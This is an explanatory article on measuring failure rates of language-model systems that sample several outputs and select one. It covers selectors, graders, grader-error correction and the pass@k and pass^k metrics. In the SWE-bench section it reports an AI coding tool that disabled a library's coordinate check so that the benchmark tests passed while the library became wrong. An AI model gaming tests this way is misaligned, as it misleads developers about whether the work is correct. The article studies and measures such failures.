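# Measuring how often language models fail when their outputs are sampled, filtered and reranked

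## How outputs are selected, and what can go wrong

Many systems built on language models run the model several times on the same request and deliver only one of the results. The failure rate of such a system is the share of requests for which the delivered text breaks a stated criterion, for example because a program has a bug or a reply explains how to make a weapon. This rate can be far lower than the failure rate of a single run, but it can also be higher. It depends on how often the model produces a good output and how well the selection step identifies it.

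Outputs differ from run to run because the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities the model computes from the text so far. An early difference can change everything after it, so the same prompt may give a correct solution once and a wrong one the next time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH on an average of 27% of attempts. The success rate varies widely between problems, and the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 tested.

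Drawing several outputs and keeping one is now a common product feature, especially in programming tools. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can make up to four independent attempts at a task and show them all to the user, who chooses one. In version 2.2, released in December 2025, the code editor Cursor added a judge agent that compares the parallel agents' solutions once they have all finished, recommends one and explains why.

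### Generator, selector and grader

The generator is the language model that produces the outputs, and a candidate is one output it produces for a prompt. The selector, which researchers often call a verifier, picks or rejects candidates. It may be a program, a second model, a vote, or a Codex user reading four versions of the same fix. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure in the measurement.

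The selector and the grader are easy to confuse because the same kind of tool can serve as either. For code, both are usually unit tests, which run part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, kept the two separate on one benchmark by dividing each task's tests into visible ones for selection and held-out ones for grading. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, selected programs with the original tests of two benchmarks and graded them with much larger test sets. Some programs passed the original tests but failed the larger sets. Without the separate grading tests, all of these programs would have counted as successes. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, apply a similar rule to questions about medical images by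 not allowing the selector to consult the reference answer.

A better result after selection is not, by itself, evidence of good selection, because a capable model used as a selector may solve the question itself, with little help from the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested five selectors on one fixed set of candidate answers to questions about videos. The weakest selector gained the most from seeing the candidates, but weak selectors also tended to choose answers by their position in the list and ignore the video.

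### Four ways of selecting

Suppose the correct answer to an arithmetic problem is 18 and the generator has produced ten candidates. Three give 18 as the answer, four give 24, and the other three give 20, 21 and 30.

In filtering, or rejection sampling, the system draws candidates one at a time and delivers the first that passes an acceptance test. The test may be a set of unit tests or a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts into classes such as harmful and harmless. A filter also needs a rule for when no candidate passes before the budget runs out. In that case, the filter Iyengar analyses delivers nothing, which Iyengar counts as a failure. Galanti and colleagues instead deliver the candidate with the highest average token log-probability under the generator. These two rules can give different failure rates for the same candidates and tests.

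Best-of-N draws a fixed number N of candidates, scores each one and delivers the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, which learns to predict how good a response is, typically from people's choices between pairs of responses. Best-of-N delivers a candidate even when all N are bad. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain that it succeeds only if the best score among the correct candidates exceeds the best score among the incorrect ones. Drawing more candidates can sometimes do harm because a single incorrect one with an unusually high score is enough to spoil the result.

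A majority vote also draws N candidates, but it delivers the most common final answer among them. It needs no second model, but a program must be able to compare the answers, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice questions better than essays. Despite the method's name, the correct answer needs only more votes than any single wrong answer, even if that is less than half the total. In the arithmetic example, 24 wins with four votes, so the system delivers a wrong answer. If the seven wrong candidates had all given different answers, the correct answer, 18, would have won with three votes.

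A scoring method can sometimes pick a correct answer even when most of the candidates are wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports separate results for prompts where only a minority of the 32 sampled candidates were correct. The paper's learned selector chose a correct candidate for 92.9% of these prompts on Countdown, a number puzzle, but did so for only 38.3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

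The remaining method is to decline to answer. The system computes a confidence value for its answer, for example the share of votes behind it, and delivers the answer only if that value reaches a threshold. With a threshold of one half, the system does not answer the arithmetic problem, because 24 has only 40% of the votes. The user avoids a wrong answer but does not get the right one. Measuring such a system takes two numbers: the failure rate among the questions it answers, and the answer rate, which is the share of questions it answers. Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", but others, including Iyengar, use that word for the probability that at least one candidate is correct.

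### Three failure rates from the same ten candidates

A candidate picked at random from the ten is wrong 70% of the time. A filter might instead use a classifier that accepts two of the candidates that end in 18 and two of those that end in 24. If the candidates arrive in random order and the filter stops at the first one it accepts, it is equally likely to stop at any of these four, so it delivers a wrong answer 50% of the time. A perfect selector, which picks a good candidate whenever there is one, never fails on this pool. Majority vote does worse than random picking here and fails every time. The generator and its ten outputs are the same in all four cases.

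The failure rate of the selected output is the one that matters to users. The delivered failure rate is its average over many prompts, weighted by how often they occur in use. The perfect selector, which researchers often call an oracle, is mostly used for measurement, because an evaluator computes its failure rate from the grader's labels, which a working system does not have. Formal mathematics is an exception, because a working system can use a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs.

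An experiment by Galanti and colleagues gives the same three rates for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on four programming benchmarks. For each task, they drew 50 candidates and ran the visible tests on all of them. Among the candidates that passed, they selected the one with the highest average log-probability and used hidden tests to check whether it was correct. The table restates their success rates as failure rates.

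| Benchmark | One random draw | Selected from 50 | Perfect selector, 50 candidates | Lost in selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 10.7% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 4.3 |
| MBPP+ | 22.8% | 16.4% | 11.4% | 5.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.2% | 65.7% | 65.7% | 0.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 73.3% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 3.8 |

On BigCodeBench, a single sampled program fails on nearly three in four tasks, while the program the system selects fails on one in three. Using the first rate to judge the whole system, or the second to judge the model alone, would be badly misleading.

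### No good candidate, or a good one passed over

A selected output can fail in two ways. Either the generator produced no good candidate, or it produced one and the selector chose something else. Iyengar writes the probability of success as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

Yano and colleagues break the same quantity down by the number k of correct candidates among the N:

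P(success) = Σₖ P(k of the N candidates are correct) × A(k)

Here A(k) is the probability that the selector picks a correct candidate when the pool contains k correct candidates. In the arithmetic example, which has three correct candidates, A(3) is one half for the filter. A(0) is zero for any selector, because the pool has no correct candidate to pick. A generator that is right on 30% of independent draws will still produce no correct candidates in about 2.8% of fresh pools of ten (0.7^10).

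The balance between the two kinds of failure varies widely. In the table, every failure on LiveCodeBench is a task for which none of the 50 candidates was correct, so a better selector would not have helped. On HumanEval+, selection accounts for 4.3 of the 6.1 points. In older results on MATH, it accounts for nearly all of the failures. According to Iyengar, with enough samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at least one candidate is correct for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote stays near 43%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this difference the generation-verification gap, defined as the share of questions with at least one correct candidate (pass@k) minus the share for which the system selects a correct one.

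Galanti and colleagues also had a compressed 7-billion-parameter model write the tests used to choose among its programs. On BigCodeBench, with 50 candidates per task, the failure rate was 46.5%, compared with 32.1% when the benchmark's visible tests were used instead. To find out why, they raised the number of candidates to 500 and looked at which generated tests each program passed. Sometimes a correct and an incorrect program passed exactly the same tests, so no rule based on those results could tell them apart. This added between 5.4 and 18.6 percentage points to the failure rate, depending on the benchmark, and was clearest on BigCodeBench. In other cases the results contained the needed information but the selection rule failed to use it, which added another 4.3 to 7.7 points. Better tests would reduce the first loss and a better rule the second, but neither would help with the 57%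 of LiveCodeBench tasks for which none of the 500 candidates was correct.

These calculations assume that the system delivers one of its candidates unchanged, but not all systems do. Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini model, generates many ideas in parallel and may revise or combine them before it answers, according to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*. A combined answer can be right even when every separate attempt was wrong, so the perfect selector's failure rate is no longer a lower limit on the system's failure rate.

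### False accepts and false rejects

The classifier in the arithmetic example accepted two wrong candidates (false accepts) and rejected one correct candidate (a false reject). When a filter makes a false reject, the system draws another candidate, which usually just takes more time and computation. A false accept ends the search and gives the user a bad output.

These error rates also depend on the denominator. The classifier accepted two of the seven wrong candidates, a false accept rate of 29%, but half of the candidates it accepted were wrong. The second figure is higher because wrong candidates outnumbered correct ones before filtering. With a better generator and the same classifier, a smaller share of the accepted answers would be wrong.

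Papers usually use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings depend on what the selector detects. Stroebl and colleagues treat passing the tests as the positive result, so a faulty program that passes is a false positive. For a classifier that looks for harmful text, flagging a reply is the positive result, so a harmful reply that it misses is a false negative. Both errors are false accepts. Comparing a "false positive rate" from a coding paper with one from a paper on safety filters may therefore mean comparing bad outputs that were accepted with good outputs that were rejected.

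Error rates also depend on the source of the prompts. A prompt is in-distribution for a selector if it comes from the same source as the data used to train or tune that selector. It is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source, such as another subject, a harder set of problems, or a collection written to cause failures.

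## What counts as a failure, and who decides

A failure rate depends on what the grader counts as a failure. The US standards agency NIST defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required" without failure, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this does not specify what is required. Requirements such as "be correct" and "be safe" are similarly vague. Two people who both want safe outputs may disagree about whether a rude joke is safe, and a program cannot test for safety without a more specific definition.

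### From a wish to a rule

A usable criterion starts with a written rule about something a grader can find in the output. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) uses the rule behind Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier trained on online comments, which counts a text as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Applying this rule still takes judgement, so at least three people rated each text as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or "not sure". The researchers dropped the "not sure" ratings and averaged the rest, scoring both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0.

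To turn such averages into a count of failures, an evaluator also needs a cut-off and a rule for breaking ties. Even three raters can tie if one answers "not sure" and the other two disagree. The "not sure" option captured little of the disagreement in this study, which was mostly between raters who had each given a definite answer. Only about 1% of the ratings were "not sure", yet agreement between raters was moderate (0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

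How unsure cases are counted matters most when failures are rare. If 1,000 outputs include 10 clear failures and 10 unsure cases, the failure rate is 1% when unsure cases count as good and 2% when they count as failures. With 300 clear failures, the same 10 unsure cases would only raise the rate from 30% to 31%.

A rule for borderline cases can prevent many of these disputes. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, rewrote the instructions for the language models it uses as judges. The old rule against flattery failed any response with three or more phrases of excessive praise in a short span, and it wrongly failed warm but accurate feedback on a pupil's essay. Under the new rule, the flattery must be unambiguous and dominate the response, and the number of phrases is only supporting evidence. The change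 also narrows what counts as a failure, so rates measured under the two rules are not comparable.

Using several graders reduces the influence of any one grader's mistakes, but the rule for combining their votes determines which mistakes remain. Suppose three graders each catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of good outputs, and their errors are independent.

| An output is a failure if | Failures caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged |
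|---|---|---|
| any grader flags it | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| at least two flag it | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| all three flag it | 72.9% | 0.01% |

MagicSchool uses the unanimous rule, with up to five runs of the same judge, because its analysts have little time to review false alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues warn against using this rule to block harmful messages in real time, where a missed failure does more harm.

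Language-model judges' errors are correlated, so real panels gain less than the table suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. In one set of comparisons, the median of the three never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. That judge had an advantage, though, because it was picked using the same data.

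### Answers that pass one criterion and fail another

Suppose a web page gives the wrong year for a treaty, and an assistant repeats the year and cites the page. The answer passes if the cited source only has to support the claim, but fails if the claim has to be true. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) lists this case among the ways systems that retrieve documents can go wrong, and treats the correctness of an answer as separate from the correctness of its citation. The right criterion depends on the use. A tool that summarises a contract should follow the contract, while a user who asks for a drug dose needs the true one.

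Even "supported by the source" is hard to grade with a yes or no, because an answer may drop a qualifier, reverse the direction of a finding, or attach a real claim to an unrelated context. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) therefore scores each citing sentence on five levels and counts a score of 2 or lower as a failure. The scale shows which sentences are borderline, and a reader who wants a stricter standard can raise the cut-off.

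Code raises the same problem, because passing the tests stands in for doing what the developers wanted. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied fixes that three AI tools had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In one issue, a mathematics library sometimes rejected valid points because it misclassified their coordinates as imaginary. The developers corrected the check. One tool instead switched the check off in the affected mode, which removed the error message and passed the benchmark's tests, but the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

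The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted fixes failed. They then used a language model to write tests to distinguish each accepted fix from the developers' own, and 29.6% of the fixes behaved differently. A difference is not always an error, since the issue may allow several behaviours. They inspected 77 of the differing fixes by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. If that sample is typical, about 11% of all accepted fixes were wrong, and the tools' published success rates were roughly six percentage points too high.

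### Errors in the answer key

For questions with a fixed answer, a program often grades each output against an answer key. Keys contain mistakes too. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks on which models scored so highly that many researchers blamed the remaining errors on bad labels. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the key where only the answer was wrong, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They call the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible.

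They removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and relabelled another. One removed question begins with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty. They also removed 41, 66 and 86 questions from three reading-comprehension sets of 250 each. The table shows how much the cleaning changed the average number of errors per model on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Errors per model, original | Errors per model, cleaned | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
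|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Bad labels had therefore both hidden real failures and created false ones. All 24 models in the study, which were current in January 2025, still made at least one mistake on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect model would appear to fail on the uncleaned set.

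If every model gives the answer in the key, nobody inspects the question, so the cleaning misses any error in that key. The method is therefore better at removing false failures than at finding false successes, and its counts of bad questions are lower bounds.

### Why grader errors matter more as failures get rarer

Suppose 0.1% of outputs are failures. A grader flags 95% of the failures (its catch rate) and wrongly flags 0.4% of the good outputs (its false-flag rate). In one million outputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 failures and 3,996 of the 999,000 good outputs. Those 4,946 flags give a reported failure rate of 0.49%, almost five times the true rate, even though the grader is right about more than 99% of the outputs.

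The same grader gives very different results at other failure rates:

| True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.86% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.35% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 0.49% | 19% |
| 0.01% | 0.41% | 2% |

When 10% of outputs fail, the failures the grader misses and the good outputs it wrongly flags nearly cancel out. As failures become rarer, the grader misses fewer of them but wrongly flags about as many good outputs as before, so the reported rate never falls below 0.4%, however good the outputs become.

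This distorts any measurement of selection, because the purpose of selection is to make failures rarer. A selector that cuts the true failure rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 90% of the failures, but the reported rate falls by only 63%, so the selector looks much less effective than it is.

Pinterest uses a language-model grader to estimate what share of views on its platform go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when the true share is 0.1%, a false-flag rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Missing 10% of the violations would lower the estimate by only about a tenth. The company therefore tunes the grader mainly to avoid false flags, while requiring it to catch a minimum share of violations. Its experts find that most of the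 false flags are borderline cases under the written rule.

At MagicSchool, Rohlfs and colleagues ran 21 judges, each looking for a different kind of failure, on 2,482 synthetic test cases. The judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were real failures. After the team rewrote the rules, chose a suitable model for each judge and introduced panels that had to agree unanimously, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real. The judges also caught all 570 examples of blatant failure that the team had written as a check. That check doesn't measure how many moderate failures the judges miss. The team also tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, so the improvement on new cases may be smaller.

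### Correcting the reported rate

If the grader's two error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true failure rate. The observed rate is the sum of the failures caught and the good outputs wrongly flagged:

observed rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

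In the example, this is (0.4946% − 0.4%) / (95% − 0.4%) = 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above, for failure rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the first equation to convert a safety limit on the failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs the grader flags. With this grader, a 0.1% limit on failures becomes a 0.4946% limit on flagged outputs.

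An evaluator estimates the two error rates by having people label a sample of outputs that the grader has also judged. These estimates add uncertainty to the corrected failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that accounts for it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They simulated a grader that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones, with 1,000 test outputs and 200 human labels. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

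The correction works poorly when failures are much rarer than false flags. In the example, estimating the false-flag rate at 0.3% instead of 0.4% would double the corrected failure rate to 0.2%, and estimating it at 0.5% would make the corrected rate negative. Labelling 1,000 good outputs gives the false-flag rate a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the failure rate the evaluator wants to measure. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of its judge's error rates on a set of film recommendations from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

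For such rare failures, an evaluator can often find a better use for human labels than estimating the grader's false-flag rate. In the example, using the labels to count failures directly in a random sample gives about half the standard error. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a corrected judge has its greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half of the outputs fail. People can also check a random sample of the flagged outputs. In the example, they would find that 19.2% are real failures, so real flagged failures make up 0.095% of all outputs. Dividing by the catch rate gives the failure rate of 0.1% without an estimate of the false-flag rate. Estimating the catch rate still requires a separate search for failures the grader missed.

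A weak grader also magnifies errors in the observed failure rate. If it catches 50% of failures and wrongly flags 40% of good outputs, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten. A grader that flags nothing gives no usable information unless its catch rate is known. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and concludes that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate.

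The formula also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the outputs under test. Updating the grader's underlying model can break this assumption. At MagicSchool, a new version of the model behind one grader cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the outputs had not become worse.

A judge's error rates can also differ between two generators. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open-weight models, on university-level biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

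Fiedler also tried another method, prediction-powered inference. It takes each model's accuracy on a human-labelled sample of its own answers and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average on the full test set and on that sample. The result correctly favoured Gemma, but the 14.9-point gap was too large. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method also becomes biased if the failure rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the test set, as Lee and colleagues show.

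Selection can make both methods inaccurate. The selected outputs are not a random sample of the candidates, so selection changes the failure rate and can also change how often the grader errs. Labels for the correction should therefore come from delivered outputs.

### Why the selector should not also be the grader

In the arithmetic example from the previous section, the filter delivered a wrong answer half the time. Grading the delivered answers with the filter's own classifier would have shown no failures, because the classifier had already accepted all of them. Best-of-N has a similar problem when the same score is used for selection and grading, since a bad candidate selected for its high score also gets a high grade.

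In their 2021 study, Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a classifier based on BERT, an earlier language model, and graded them with a different one, Perspective API. Their generator had 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each prompt, they sampled up to four candidates and delivered the first with a toxicity score below 0.01 from the BERT classifier, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. With non-toxic prompts, the chance that Perspective API scored at least one of 25 delivered texts as toxic fell from 44% without filtering to 5% with it. It fell to 1% when the researchers also trained the generator on data from which they had removed the more toxic documents.

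People agreed with the automatic grader that the texts had become less toxic on average, but disagreed with it about the texts that still received high toxicity scores. After the strongest filtering, most of these were false flags. Some of this is expected, because removing toxic texts leaves a larger share of false flags among the texts that still score high. The errors also had a pattern, with the word "gay" appearing in 30.2% of the high-scoring texts from the model with the most heavily filtered training data. Lowering the automatic score further might therefore have removed harmless text about gay people without making the outputs any less toxic.

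An automatic grader can also make the opposite error and miss failures. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. The same model then judged the programs without seeing a reference solution, and hidden unit tests measured whether they worked. With one candidate per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the true pass rate. When the judge chose from 16 candidates, the gap grew to 58.8 points. An evaluator who relied on the judge would have reported a large improvement, although the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

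Using a different language model as the grader helps only partly. In a related test, Zhou gave wrong programs to three judges from two model families, and all three accepted the same 16.4% of them, 2.4 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Hidden tests and human labels are safer because their errors are less likely to match the selector's, although tests also miss some failures, as the incorrect fixes on SWE-bench show.

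Zhou also had the judge write its own solution before assessing a candidate. This reduced the 16-candidate gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

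## Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

A model that succeeds on 80% of its attempts may solve 80% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, or it may have an 80% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. In the second case, a selector choosing among several attempts will have a correct candidate for nearly every task, but no single attempt is safe to rely on. The metrics pass@k and pass^k distinguish these cases.

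pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the probability that all k succeed. If p is the model's success rate on a task, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, except on tasks where the model always succeeds or always fails.

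*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, for customer-service agents, which are models that act through software tools. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits programming because a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works. A customer-service agent usually gets one attempt at each request, and customers with the same request should get the same result. On the benchmark's retail tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

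### What a perfect selector would achieve

pass@k is also the success rate of a perfect selector with k candidates, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, so the generation-verification gap measures the loss in selection.

Chen and colleagues measured this loss for Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 handwritten problems. Codex-S passed the tests for 37.7% of the problems when it generated one program for each, and at least one program passed for 77.5% when it generated 100. Choosing the program with the highest average token log-probability gave 44.5%, which is 6.8 points better than a single draw but 33 points worse than a perfect selector. Galanti and colleagues' 2026 system, which could also run visible tests, lost at most five points with 50 candidates.

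The two rates can be compared fairly only if they come from the same sampling settings. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the outputs more varied, so a perfect selector is more likely to find a correct one among them, even if each is less likely to be correct.

### Estimating both metrics from repeated runs

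The true success rate p is unknown, so an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Of these groups of k runs, C(n − c, k) contain no success and C(c, k) contain only successes. This gives the estimates for one task:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, k) is zero when a is smaller than k. Both estimators are unbiased, so their average over many repetitions of the experiment would equal the true value. Each group of k runs is a fair sample of k independent attempts, and averaging over all the groups introduces no bias. The formulas need at least k runs per task, and more runs make the estimates less noisy. Chen and colleagues used 200 runs to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

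A simpler method is to substitute the observed success rate, c/n, for p. These "plug-in" estimates are biased: on average, they are too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. For example, if the true success rate is 80%, pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 16.8%. Overestimating the rate by ten points gives 43.0%, which is 26 points too high, while underestimating it by ten points gives 5.8%, which is only 11 points too low.

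### Eight successes in ten runs

Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of a task. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs avoids both failures, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

We can't learn much about this one task from either number. The table shows what each estimator would give if the true success rate were 80% and the true pass^8 were therefore 16.8%.

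| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average estimate | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimator is right on average, but its standard deviation is 30 points. The plug-in estimator is about as noisy and is also 12 points too high on average. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces the noise to about 3 points but leaves the plug-in estimator's 12-point bias, so the unbiased estimator is the better choice for a benchmark average. Ten runs are too few to measure pass^8 for a single task with either method.

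*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. After ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 44% to 97%, which puts pass^8 between 0.2% and 82%. Even a precise estimate of pass^8 would apply only to repeated attempts at one task, and eight users may make different requests.

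### What the average hides

The next table compares three imaginary benchmarks on which a model succeeds in 80% of attempts overall.

| Success rates on individual tasks | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | >99.9% | 16.8% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 80% | >99.9% | 50.8% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

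In the second row, pass^8 is about 51%, the average of 100% and 1.7% (0.6^8). Nearly all of it comes from the half of the tasks on which the model never fails. Every failure is in the other half, which readers cannot tell from the 80% average.

For the same reason, an evaluator cannot calculate pass^k by raising the average success rate to the power k. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, that would give 0.61^8, or 1.9%. The measured pass^8 was much higher, at 25%, because GPT-4o's failures were concentrated in some of the tasks.

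### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and workplace support. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a database, for example to issue a refund. A program compares the final database with the required one, and any missing, wrong or extra change counts as a failure. For 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message.

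The table gives results for five of the models. The last two columns come from the paper's counts of tasks that a model solved in all 20 runs or in none.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 25.4% |
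| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 81.9% |

Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of the 18 models, 93.89%, but its pass^20 is only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single-attempt accuracy, with almost the same score as Kimi-K3, but second on pass^20. Its results rarely changed from run to run, whereas Kimi-K3 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on four-fifths of the tasks.

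Which of the two models is better depends on the system around it. With a perfect selector and 20 candidates, Kimi-K3 would fail on 6% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 29%. Without a selector, they would fail about equally often, but GPT-6 Astra would mostly fail on the same tasks each time. Selection is harder to use here than in programming, because the system would have to try each candidate on a copy of the database before changing the real one.

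Li and colleagues use the unbiased estimator for pass@20 but say they use the plug-in estimator, (c/20)^20, for pass^20, where c is the number of successful runs. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. With 20 runs and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs. The plug-in estimate is higher because tasks with some failures still add to it, and a task with 19 successes scores 36%. Grok-4.3, for example, has a published pass^20 of 0.72% although it solved no task in all 20 runs.

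Kimi-K3's unbiased figure of 13.4% lies below the paper's 95% confidence interval for pass^20, which runs from 14.4% to 20.8%. The interval accounts for uncertainty about which tasks are in the benchmark, but not for the estimator's bias. Claude Opus 5's published figure equals its unbiased one, so that row does not appear to use the plug-in formula. The column of tasks solved in all 20 runs is therefore a fairer basis for comparing the models. Using it leaves their order unchanged but widens Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Astra from 0.6 to 2 points.

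With so many runs, small error rates in the test setup also matter. Li and colleagues count software errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs. If such errors affected 1% of runs at random, even a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of only 82%. A grader that wrongly failed 1% of good runs would have the same effect.

### Why repeated runs differ

Large gaps appear with fewer runs too. On *E-Bench* (2026), another test of agents that use tools, Kimi-K3's pass@3 is 87.6% and its pass^3 is 58.8%. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) ran programming agents three times per task. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 43.5% of attempts but passed all three on only 29.2% of tasks. Scores for different values of k are not comparable, because pass^20 is much harsher than pass^3.

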